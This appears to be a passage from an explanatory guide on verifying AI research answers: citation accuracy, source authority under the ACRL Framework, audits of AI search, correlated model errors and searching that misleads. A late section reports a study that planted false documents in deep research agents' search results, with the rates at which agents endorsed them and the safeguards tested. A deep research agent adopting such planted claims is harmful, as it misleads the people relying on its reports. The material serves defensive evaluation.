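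Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The "42%" in the paper's summary is the average of these two falls, in percentage points. At every depth, at least 92% of the links opened and at least 92% of the pages were on topic, so readers who checked only for working links and relevant pages would not notice the fall in support.

Onweller and colleagues call their last measure factual accuracy, but it shows only whether the cited page supports the sentence. It therefore fails a true sentence with the wrong link and passes a false one that repeats a bad page. More searching could in principle make a report truer and more complete while making its citations worse, and their experiment would not show this. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, has its judge decide separately whether a claim is true and whether the cited source supports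 it.

Models may lose track of facts as the number of sources grows. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* offers some support for this. It examined three deep research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of their sentences. In one of the systems, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of its sentences. Reading more of each source also seems to help. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), showing a small model more of each source raised the share of supported citations from 45% to 58%.

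Seo and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Answers with one to five citations misrepresented 34% of their sources, compared with 28% for answers with more than 20. But models differ in how many sources they cite, and at least one of the more faithful models cited many, which could explain the difference. The number of citations is also a poor measure of how long a model searched. Onweller and colleagues changed the search limit while keeping the model the same, so their evidence is better, though it comes from only two models. Whichever pattern holds, a long list of sources doesn't justify checking less.

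### How often scholars misquote their sources

People also get references wrong. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* quotes a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine* who warned, long before AI, that cited sources might be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary".

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies in which researchers compared about 32,000 statements in medical texts with the sources they cited. They estimate that 16.9% of the statements misrepresented the source in some way and that 8.0% did so seriously. In one serious error, a paper made a strong claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. In a minor one, a paper referred to 42 patients when the source described 42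 abscesses in 40 patients.

The error rate has not improved since the 1980s. The same researchers had put it at 25.4% in Jergas and Baethge (2015), *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*. The new figure is lower because the new analysis allows for papers that cite the same source several times. With that correction, the older studies give 17.0%.

The 30.6% that Seo and colleagues found is most comparable to the 8.0% rate of serious errors among medical authors, so the models tested appear to have misrepresented sources nearly four times as often. The comparison is rough because the models were answering questions from the public, mostly using web pages, whereas medical authors write for reviewers and editors. A fairer comparison would be with a report that a person had half an hour to write. Still, medical authors also make citation errors, so zero errors is not a realistic standard,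 and it is not safe to copy a reference from a peer-reviewed paper without checking it.

### How many citations to check

Suppose a headteacher asks a deep research agent whether her school should start an hour later, and gets a report with 40 citations. Thirteen of them do not support the sentences they are attached to, though she doesn't know this yet. Two of these links are dead, and one leads to a page about school buses. The other ten lead to pages about school hours and sleep. One of the ten is a study cited as evidence that a later start raises exam results. Pupils in the study slept longer, but the researchers did not look at their exam results.

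Opening all 40 links takes a few minutes and exposes the two dead ones and the page about buses. She can find the other ten only by reading the pages. She decides to read five, chosen at random from the 40.

Her chance of finding at least one bad citation is easiest to work out from the chance of finding none. The first citation she picks is sound with probability 27/40. If it is, 26 of the remaining 39 are sound, and so on:

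27/40 × 26/39 × 25/38 × 24/37 × 23/36 ≈ 0.12

So she has an 88% chance of finding at least one bad citation among the five. If only two of the 40 were bad, the chance would be 24%.

| Bad citations out of 40 | Check 5 | Check 10 | Check 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (slightly above the rate Seo and colleagues found) | 88% | 99% | over 99% |
| 7 (about the total error rate in medical papers) | 64% | 89% | over 99% |
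| 2 | 24% | 44% | 76% |

Checking five citations is a good way to detect a bad report. The checks are nearly four times as likely to find a bad citation in the report with 13 as in the report with two, so a single failure is a strong reason to read further or to stop relying on the report. Five sound citations are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that a report is good. Even if 17 of the 40 citations were bad, five random checks would all come out clean about one time in 20.

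Finding the last few errors takes many checks. If two of the 40 citations are bad, the headteacher would have to check 27 to have a 90% chance of catching at least one, and all 40 to be sure of catching both. A person will seldom check every citation in a report, though a program might.

These figures hold only if the citations are sampled at random. Checking just the first five could mislead, because errors may cluster. One model in Seo and colleagues' study averaged 12.7 citations per answer and misrepresented 13% of its sources. If the errors had occurred at random across citations, roughly 80% of its answers would have contained at least one, but only 63% did. Part of the gap arises because answers differ in length, but some answers were probably much worse than others. The sections of a long report may differ in the same way.

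### Which citations to check first

A random sample shows how far to trust the report as a whole, but it may miss the two or three claims that the headteacher's decision probably depends on, such as the effect on exam results and the cost of changing the bus timetable. She should check those first, then use a few random checks to decide what to do about the rest. If she picks only the citations that look suspicious, she may find more errors, but she can't use the result to estimate how many remain.

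Within a sentence, it helps to know what usually goes wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sort misleading citations into types and give short examples:

- The number is wrong. The source reports side effects in 30% of participants and the citing sentence gives 50%.
- The direction is reversed. A treatment that had an effect becomes one that had none.
- The claim is too broad. A finding about Twitter becomes a finding about all social media.
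- The source covers only part of the claim, and the rest has no support.
- The source contains nothing that supports the claim.

The reader can easily check the first two by using the browser's "find" command to search for the number or the name of the treatment. The third takes more care because the page contains nearly the same sentence. The reader has to check whether the report's claim matches who was studied, where and under what conditions. Liu and colleagues produced most of their examples by distorting correct citations, so their collection does not show which types are most common in AI answers.

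A reader can't always get access to the cited passage. In a test of deep research agents on a scientific topic, *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) found that 37% of the real papers the agents cited were closed or behind a paywall. A paper's free abstract may confirm its main finding, but it often leaves out the detail needed to check a specific claim. Libraries can often get the full text through a subscription or an interlibrary loan. Until someone has read the passage, the citation is unchecked, though it may still be correct.

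## Judging whether a source deserves trust on a given question

A page cited in an AI answer can be real and support the sentence that cites it, yet still be the wrong source to rely on. Checklists such as CRAAP mostly treat authority as something a source either has or lacks. But the ACRL Framework, a statement of core concepts that many university librarians use in teaching, says that whether a source deserves trust depends partly on what the reader wants to know.

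### Six concepts in place of a list of skills

The Framework replaced ACRL's Standards of 2000, which concentrated on measurable skills. ACRL's *Background of the Framework Development* describes two drafts from 2014 that drew on two new elements, metaliteracy and the threshold concept. Metaliteracy broadens information literacy to include producing and sharing information as well as finding it. ACRL's board adopted the final text in January 2016, and ACRL then withdrew the Standards, as Bentley's *Information Literacy and Instruction* notes.

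A threshold concept is an idea that changes how a learner sees a whole subject once they grasp it. Leslie Ross, a librarian who helped lead the Framework's recent revision, compares these concepts to doors a student has to pass through. In the interview *The Framework's Next Chapter* (Miller, Ross and Maye, spring 2026), she argues that a student can mimic a skill without understanding the ideas behind it. For example, a student can learn to tick the "peer reviewed" box in a database without knowing what peer review is for.

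ACRL's *Framework for Information Literacy for Higher Education* (2015) has six of these concepts, which it calls frames:

- Authority Is Constructed and Contextual: who counts as an authority depends on the community and on the question.
- Information Creation as a Process: how people made a text affects what it is good for.
- Information Has Value: information can earn money or influence, which affects who gets heard.
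- Research as Inquiry: answers lead to further questions.
- Scholarship as Conversation: an article is one contribution to a long argument among scholars.
- Searching as Strategic Exploration: a good search changes course as the searcher learns more.

Under each frame, the Framework lists knowledge practices (things a learner can do) and dispositions (attitudes such as keeping an open mind).

### One source, two questions

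The first frame matters most for checking AI answers. Authority is "constructed" because different communities recognise different kinds of it, and "contextual" because the need behind a question helps determine how much authority a source must have. Sara Miller, Ross's co-leader, finds this frame the most natural starting point for evaluating sources. She thinks students need to see that authority varies before they can think well about a source's origins, purpose and uses.

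Whether a source deserves trust depends on what it is used for. A public relations firm for restaurants created the website minimumwage.com. The site is a poor source on whether a higher minimum wage would reduce restaurant jobs, because its backers have a stake in the answer. But it is first-hand evidence for a student writing about how the restaurant industry campaigns against higher wages. A careful review of the economics would be less useful to that student, because it covers the effect of wages on jobs rather than what the campaigners say. The student would still need a second source to show who is behind the site.

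The same difference can depend on a few words in an AI answer. A link to minimumwage.com is a poor citation for "higher wages would raise food prices" and a good one for "a site created by the industry's public relations firm argues that higher wages would raise food prices". The page supports both sentences equally well, so checking only for support would not show which citation is poor.

Communities also differ in what evidence they trust. ACRL's *Standards, Guidelines, and Frameworks* lists companion documents ACRL has published to adapt the Framework to particular fields, including journalism, sociology and social work, with one for nursing from January 2026. A reporter may build a story on an eyewitness, but a nurse choosing a treatment would want trials with many patients. Jaeger-McEnroe revised CRAAP for a course on Indigenous issues because of differences like this.

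This could be taken to justify trusting whomever one's own group trusts. A group that rejects vaccines has its own authorities, and the idea that authority is constructed explains why members believe them. It doesn't make them a good source on whether a vaccine prevents measles. That question needs evidence about who caught measles, whoever is asking, so it limits how far a community's preferences can determine which sources deserve trust. A teacher who presents only the "constructed" half of the frame gives students a reason to distrust experts but no way to choose between them.

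### What the 2026 revision did about AI

ACRL's board wanted to know whether the Framework still fitted current trends, including generative AI. A task force of sixteen reviewed more than 200 articles, ran a survey and held five focus groups. It released a first draft on April 10, 2026, and took comments for four weeks (Edwards, 2026, *Call for Feedback*). The board approved the revised Framework on September 2. *Revised Framework for Information Literacy for Higher Education* (Free, 2026) describes the draft that led to the approved version as expanded to address emerging technologies, critical approaches and changing needs in higher education.

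The task force's leaders did not think AI required new concepts. Miller said in the spring interview that the existing concepts still seemed to provide enough context for teaching about AI, and that librarians could add another frame if AI ever created a new threshold for learners. The group was instead adding AI as an example within the existing frames, including their practices and dispositions. The first draft also has a new section on teaching information literacy in today's universities, to address AI and other new subjects directly.

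Others have listed what people should be able to do. *Articulating generative AI information literacy competencies* does this for students. It draws competencies from recent writing on AI literacy, matches them to the frames of the 2015 text, and refines them with help from ChatGPT and human reviewers. ACRL (2025) based the structure of its AI competencies for library staff on the one that Sandy Hervieux and Amanda Wheatley, the creators of the ROBOT test, used for their own frames of AI literacy. ACRL acknowledges there that AI text presents many problems librarians already know, such as bias, inaccuracy and doubtful authority.

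The leaders' view holds up well for the pages an AI answer cites, because they have publishers and purposes and the frame on authority applies to them unchanged. It is less help with an answer a model gives from training alone, which has no author. "Information Creation as a Process" is more useful there, because a reader who understands how a model composes text will not mistake a fluent reference for a real one. Neither frame can cover practical details, such as how to see which pages a model opened. Competencies suit such details, but they go out of date and bring back the list of skills that the Framework was meant to replace.

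### A map that is hard to use

Librarians have complained since the Framework appeared that it is too complex and difficult to implement. Ross still hears this and calls it a misconception, because she sees the Framework as a map and not a tool. Lisa Janicke Hinchliffe of the University of Illinois took a more relaxed view in a 2016 interview with Bombaro, Harris and Odess-Harnish, regarding the Framework as one of many ACRL documents that librarians could use.

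The complaint persists. In *Where Is the Love?*, Umaña describes coming to the Framework in her first years as a librarian, after teaching eight-year-olds under state standards. She expected it to guide her lessons as those standards had. The text said it would address the emotional side of learning, but she could not find where it did. For instance, it asked students to keep an open mind when they meet conflicting perspectives, and she wondered how to teach that in a single class when the perspectives provoke strong feelings.

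Even Ross's teaching suggests that a single class has little time for concepts. She covers practical searching in every session, and twice a student has shaken her hand afterwards to thank her for explaining Boolean operators (words such as AND and OR that combine search terms). She saves the more abstract side of searching for term-long courses.

Assessment is harder still. Miller argues that threshold concepts are habits of mind that develop over time through repeated encounters, and that they need not fit existing systems of assessment. That may be true, but it makes it difficult to find out whether the teaching works. Free's account of the revision mentions articles, a survey, focus groups and webinars, but no test of what students had learned. The trials that Fendt and colleagues pooled tested particular teaching methods, not the Framework. Sourcing is the closest of these methods to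 the Framework, but we can infer little from its success about whether students understand that authority is contextual.

Most such tests could not show whether students had grasped the frame, because they assign each source one correct rating. A better test would ask students to judge the same source for two different questions, which would take a few minutes and require no new theory. Students who had grasped the frame should trust minimumwage.com for one question and not for the other, while those who had only learned to spot lobby groups would reject it both times.

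Both versions of the Framework remain in circulation. In *C&RL News*, Free (2026) invited librarians in November to write about their use or criticism of either one.

### Twelve systems and 3,996 sources

AI systems also choose sources, and two large audits have examined their choices. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions to eight language models with web search, three AI search tools and Google. The questions fell into five equal groups: shopping, facts that take several steps to find, claims to check, debates, and the sort of thing people ask on Quora. They scored the 3,996 pages the systems cited or returned, counting only the top five of Google's results.

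Each page received a score from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three concern its content:

- relevance to the question
- factual accuracy
- objectivity

The other five concern the page and its publisher:

- freshness
- openness about who owns the site
- a named author with credentials
- the reputation of the website, which Jin and colleagues call domain authority
- a clear layout without intrusive advertisements

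The overall score gives the content measures one and a half times the weight of the others and converts the total to a maximum of 100.

| System | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Website reputation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 89.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 83.4 |
| Gensee | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 81.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 81.3 |
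| Exa | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 80.1 |
| Google Search | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 79.0 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 78.3 |
| Tavily | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 78.3 |

GPT-5 came first on six of the eight measures but scored slightly below Google on relevance. The other eleven systems scored within about five points of one another, so their order means much less than GPT-5's lead. All the models in the table now have successors.

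A language model did the scoring. Two graduate students had graded 45 pages by hand, and Jin and colleagues used these pages both to tune the model and, apparently, to test it. They write that its scores stayed within half a point of the students' on every measure, but the average gap in their own figures is larger on three measures, including freshness, at 0.91. Averaging over thousands of pages removes most random error, but it would not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for government websites. One of the researchers is also affiliated with the company behind Gensee, which came third.

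Jin and colleagues conclude that the quality of sources strongly affects the quality of answers, but their evidence is thin. On the 20 questions with several steps, systems that cited more accurate pages tended to answer better, while systems that cited pages with well-identified authors tended to answer worse. This comparison covers only nine systems and 20 questions, and its source scores are averages over all 100 questions.

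### AI search against Google and Bing

The second audit is much larger but uses cruder measures. For *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) entered 55,936 queries into six AI search services and into Google and Bing. The queries included topics trending in the United States in summer 2025, related questions that Google suggested, and 2,281 controversial questions from Quora. More than a quarter of the queries were about arts and entertainment and 17% were about sport, so the results may not hold for medicine or law.

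The AI services cited an average of 4.3 links per answer, compared with 10.3 on a first page of ordinary search results. Grok gave no links in 82% of its answers and Gemini gave none in 38%. Of all the websites in the study, 37% appeared only in AI answers and 38% appeared in both AI answers and ordinary search results. A person who switches to AI search therefore sees fewer sources per question, and many of them are sites that ordinary search did not show.

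They were not better sites by the study's measures. Zhang and colleagues measured credibility using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. Most of the AI services scored between Google and Bing, and Gemini scored lowest. Security companies flagged about 0.35% of all the websites as malicious, and the share for each AI service was similar to those for Google and Bing.

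Much of the difference in credibility scores comes from how often each service cites Wikipedia, which is rated −0.9 and made up 32% of all rated citations and 41% of Gemini's. Bing scored highest partly because 28% of its rated citations went to bing.com, which is rated 6.3. It would be strange to conclude that a search engine serves readers better by sending them to its own pages instead of an encyclopedia.

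Zhang and colleagues also found that the sites cited only by AI services tended to have less traffic and more links to other sites. In a separate comparison, the pages that AI services cited were easier to read. This doesn't prove that the models favour such features, because the services may search different parts of the web. If the models do favour them, they share an old weakness of checklists, because publishers can supply plenty of links and simple text without knowing anything about the subject.

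The two audits have compatible results, and the choice of system appears to matter more than whether it uses AI. In SourceBench, GPT-5 beat Google by nine points, but five other AI systems scored below Google. The larger study found no general advantage for AI services, but it used a faster version of GPT-5.

### Reputation is only part of authority

The ratings in the larger study measure only reputation. Wikipedia gets the same rating, −0.9, as a source for a film's release date and for a child's dose of a drug. The ratings also cover mainly news outlets, so they offer little information about a hospital's website or a specialist society.

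SourceBench goes further, because it scores relevance to the question and considers the period the question is about when scoring freshness. Its other six measures would give the same scores whatever the question. Its definition of factual accuracy also relies on reputation, since full marks require claims backed by primary sources, by which Jin and colleagues mean government, education and science. A patient's accurate account of recovering from an operation would be unlikely to get full marks.

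The arithmetic shows how little the question counts. The three content scores have a weight of 1.5 and the other five a weight of 1, so the maximum is 1.5 × 15 + 25 = 47.5. Take a page with full marks on everything except relevance, where it gets the lowest score of 1:

100 × (1.5 × (1 + 5 + 5) + 25) / 47.5 ≈ 87

A page that is useless for answering the question would therefore score higher than the average source from every system except GPT-5. Under the same rule, minimumwage.com would lose points for its hidden backers and single agenda even when the question was about the restaurant lobby's arguments, and a prestigious review of wage economics could score higher on that question.

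Reputation is still worth measuring. It is easy to look up and harder to fake than a neat list of references, and the fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study relied on it when they chose which search results to open. It works best for ruling sources out. A background check on a publisher, which a model can also write, serves the same purpose, but readers cannot use either to choose the right source from several respectable ones.

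### Scoring a source for a purpose

A standard that depends on the question would have to start with the question. Before looking at any pages, the grader would write down what kind of source could settle it:

| Question | Suitable source | Respectable but unsuitable source |
|---|---|---|
| Would a higher minimum wage cost restaurant jobs? | A review of many studies by economists with no stake in the result | A newspaper interview with one restaurant owner |
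| How does the restaurant lobby argue against it? | The lobby's own websites | The same review of studies |
| Who is PayPal's chief executive? | The company's current list of executives | A two-year-old article on the company's site |
| What is it like to recover from a knee replacement? | Accounts by people who have had one | A surgical textbook |

The score would then have to treat a bad fit as disqualifying. SourceBench adds its measures together, so a good reputation can make up for irrelevance. If the grader instead multiplied the rest of the score by a fit rating from 0 to 1, the textbook would score close to zero on the last question, however eminent its authors were.

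Such a standard would also need better graders. Two graduate students can agree on whether a page has too many advertisements, but they may not know which sources nurses or economists respect. When communities disagree about a source, the grader should record the disagreement, because an average would hide what the Framework tells students to look for. This grading would take far more work than looking up a rating, and the results would be harder to compare between systems.

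Current models can check sources against what the user needs. Jin and colleagues traced the steps that two versions of DeepSeek took when asked for a laptop that met several requirements. The search tool returned pages that concentrated on one requirement. The ordinary version used them anyway, while the version trained to reason identified the mismatch and searched again for the missing requirements. This example covers only one shopping question, and matching a page to a list of features is easier than judging who has authority on a disputed subject.

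## Finding independent confirmation, and when searching misleads

Even a source that suits the question can be wrong, so it makes sense to check a second one. The second source helps only if its information was obtained independently of the first, and web pages often repeat one another.

### Tracing a claim to its origin

Suppose the headteacher's report on school hours says that a school in a nearby town moved its start to 10 a.m. and saw its exam results rise by 8%. The report cites a newspaper, an education blog and a charity's newsletter. To find out how many sources she really has, she can work backwards:

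1. Open each page and follow its link or credit for the claim, then do the same on the next page, until she reaches someone who observed or measured the thing itself.
2. If a page gives no credit, search for its most distinctive figure or phrase in quotation marks and look for the earliest page that has it.
3. Compare the details. The same quotation or the same mistake on all three pages suggests a common origin.
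4. Look for someone who could have found out in a different way.

If all three pages lead to a press release from the school, she has only one source, and the school has an interest in the result. The exam board would be a second source, because it keeps its own records. SIFT's last move, tracing a claim to its original context, also starts by following pages back to where the claim came from, but here she needs to count how many separate origins there are as well.

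### Why three copies count as one

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the starting odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

The headteacher starts at even odds, 1 to 1. If each source is four times as likely to state the claim when it is true as when it is false, three independent sources that state it raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 64/65, or about 98%.

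A page that copies the press release would repeat the claim whether or not it was true, so the copy multiplies the odds by 1. One source and two copies therefore give odds of 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

Some pages fall in between. A newspaper that phoned the exam board before printing the story has done its own check, which might double the odds that the claim is true. The starting odds matter too, as the last column shows for a claim that seemed unlikely at first.

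| What she found | Starting at 1 to 1 | Starting at 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 64 to 1 (98%) | 6.4 to 1 (86%) |
| One source, one partly checked retelling, one copy | 8 to 1 (89%) | 0.8 to 1 (44%) |
| Three copies of one source | 4 to 1 (80%) | 0.4 to 1 (29%) |

Nobody can measure such a factor for a real newspaper, so the numbers are only illustrative. A lack of coverage is also evidence. If the local paper would almost certainly have covered a jump in exam results and didn't, the odds that the jump happened should go down.

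### Asking several models the same question

Asking two other AI models the same question does not provide two independent checks on the first answer, even if a different company made each model. Models learn from much of the same text, and their mistakes coincide far more often than they would by chance.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Because the models' errors were correlated, their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The formula is k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, here 0.39. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the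 majority of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

By the same formula, three such models count as about 1.7 votes. If one model's answer multiplies the odds by four, three that agree would give roughly 10 to 1 (91%), compared with 64 to 1 for three independent sources. Adding more models helps little, because the formula has a ceiling of 2.6 votes, or about 35 to 1. The conversion is rough, since the formula was built for averages rather than odds, but it suggests that no number of such models would match three independent sources.

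The correlation between models' errors depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

The same problem occurs with factual questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and no web access. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A few of the hardest questions were faulty or relied on a document the models never saw, which would lead the models to the same "error", but these questions can't account for most of the overlap.

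Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 older models and found that the more accurate ones shared more errors, even across companies. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examined a more recent pool of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice as many as predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

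Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why with a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is again the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4% of them. Gorbett and colleagues, using a classifier that read the models' internal activity, found correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, which would raise that 4% to 9.8% and 8.2%. The measured rates of shared error were 9.8% and 8.9%, and with another classifier the mixed-family pairs did slightly worse. Finding a more accurate model is likely to help more than finding a different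 one.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly provides even weaker confirmation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports that the older GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts on most of the hard science questions, and that 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

A reader also shouldn't ask a second model whether a suspicious reference exists, because different models can invent the same thing. In a study of programming, *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), 55% of the software modules that models invented appeared in the output of more than one model.

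Polling models can still show a reader when to look further, because if they disagree, at least one is wrong. A reader can also ask a model about a claim and, in a separate chat, about its opposite. A model that accepts both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72" has made a mistake, which the reader can see without checking either claim. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of text answers, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. It can't catch a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

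Models that search the web may agree because they read the same page, or because they read different pages with separate evidence. The sources to count are therefore the pages they cite rather than the models.

### When searching raised belief in false news

Searching for confirmation can mislead. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with American adults between 2019 and 2021. Each day the researchers picked popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites, and professional fact-checkers rated each one as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Participants judged the same articles, usually within two or three days of publication. The researchers encouraged some participants to search online first, and in the last experiment they required it.

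| Experiment | Comparison | Rise in "true" ratings for false stories | Rise for true stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers and non-searchers | 5.7 points | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | 7.1 points | 2.1 points* |
| 3 | As in 2, months after publication | 6.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 4 | As in 2, COVID-19 stories | 6.7 points | 3.0 points* |
| 5 | Searchers and non-searchers, with search results recorded | 10.7 points | 15 points |

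*Too small to tell apart from zero.

In the first experiment, the rise meant that about a fifth more people believed a false story. Perhaps most worrying, in the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had called a false story false called it true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed it decided it was false.

Searching also raised belief in true stories, in some experiments more than it raised belief in false ones, so it didn't simply make people worse at telling the two apart. People seem to have found some version of the story elsewhere and taken it as confirmation. Consistent with this, searching raised belief in true stories most when the article came from a low-quality site, by 23 points in the fifth experiment.

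In that experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Searches about false stories returned at least one unreliable news site for 38% of people, compared with 15% for true stories. Belief in false stories rose among people whose results included a sizable share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. People chose different search terms, so this comparison doesn't prove that the results caused the belief, though that is the obvious explanation.

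The search terms made a large difference. When people pasted in a false story's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For a headline that warned of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Few reliable writers would use the phrase, so searching for it mostly returns pages that already accept the story. Low-quality sites also reuse one another's articles, so several results that seem to confirm a story may be copies of the same article.

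The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose rating didn't depend on a single fact-checker, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments they rechecked. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a small study, had the opposite result, with 104 people finding misleading videos less credible after searching.

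The experiments also do not show that lateral reading backfires, because participants were briefly told to search for evidence about a story, not taught to investigate its publisher. The German trial of lessons in investigating publishers found no sign of harm. The findings do count against simply telling people to "look it up". A reader should search for the claim in neutral words rather than the headline's own phrases.

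### Topics with little reliable material

In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) named the gaps that such searches run into. A data void is a search term for which there is little relevant material, or mostly bad material. Their harmless example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with about 500 people. A search for it brought up mostly automatically generated pages about weather and property. Anyone who wrote a few pages about the town could probably get them onto the first page of results, and few people look beyond it.

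Breaking news creates voids quickly. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, before a man shot people in a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were linking the town and the killer to Antifa, a left-wing movement. *Newsweek* then ran the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". Search pages cut the headline off after "Murders", so a well-known magazine appeared to confirm a rumour it had only reported.

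Other voids last for years because only one side uses a phrase. Writers can create these voids deliberately by filling the web with pages that use a new term and then encouraging people to search for it.

The same gaps can affect AI answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of why chatbots sometimes cite Russian disinformation sites. They found little evidence that the sites had manipulated the models, and thought a lack of credible pages was the likelier reason. In a summary that Pulse-Z quotes, they say that 8% of the answers referred to one such network, mostly to debunk it, and that these references were concentrated in topics that mainstream outlets covered poorly. Lawfare puts more weight on deliberate campaigns that spread a story through fringe outlets until AI systems pick it up. Either way, a search-assisted answer may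 come with several links but no reliable source.

### False documents in deep research

A deep research agent reads far more than a person would, which could protect it from one bad page. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 research tasks. For each task, they invented a specific false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. In one example, they made up a new feature of a chemistry program that supposedly solved a modelling problem and had been adopted by 92% of research groups in the field.

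They inserted the documents into the search results of two openly available agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion rather than merely mentioning it. No reports failed without the documents, but an average of 54.7% failed when a single false document was available. The figure rose to 61.0% with three documents and fell slightly with five.

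The researchers gave Google's Gemini Deep Research the documents as local files. It reached the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. All three documents came from the same invented claim, so the second and third should have added almost no evidence.

The documents' appearance also mattered. The two open agents accepted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the documents looked like research papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Timing mattered more. Agents accepted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents turned up in the first search and 85.5% when they turned up just before the agent wrote its report, presumably because the agent did no further searches that might have contradicted them.

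Zhu and colleagues tried two safeguards on DeerFlow. The first was an instruction to treat everything as unverified until it found support in a primary source or in independent sources that did not just repeat the same claim. The second was another agent that checked the finished report claim by claim.

| Safeguard | Reports that adopted the false conclusion, across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
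| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Second agent checks the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both helped, but neither was reliable, and one model did worse with the two together than with either alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation. Yet when five models judged the documents one at a time, with web search, all five recognised every document in the final set as false. That result was guaranteed, because the researchers had discarded any document that a model accepted, but it does show that models could spot these particular fakes when checking them was the whole task.

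The experiment measures what happens once an agent finds a convincing fake, not how often it finds one. The false claims were also unusually hard to refute by searching, because no reliable page is likely to mention that a chemistry program lacks a feature nobody has heard of.

### When to stop and when to suspend judgment

As a rough rule, the headteacher can stop searching once no plausible finding would change what she does. At 80% confidence she might mention the other school in a meeting, but she would want more evidence before rewriting the timetable. Adding a second independent source to her first raises her confidence from 80% to 94%. A fourth would raise it only from 98% to 99.6%, which is unlikely to change her decision. More copies of a source she already has would not raise it at all, so one good attempt to find a second origin is more useful than another page of results.

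It is better to suspend judgment when every page leads back to one interested party or to no identifiable origin, when a story is only a few hours old, or when it appears only on sites that share its peculiar vocabulary. Suspending judgment means going back to roughly the odds one gave the claim before reading it, not deciding that it is false. If a decision can't wait, she can choose the option that does least harm if the claim is wrong, such as trying the later start with one year group.

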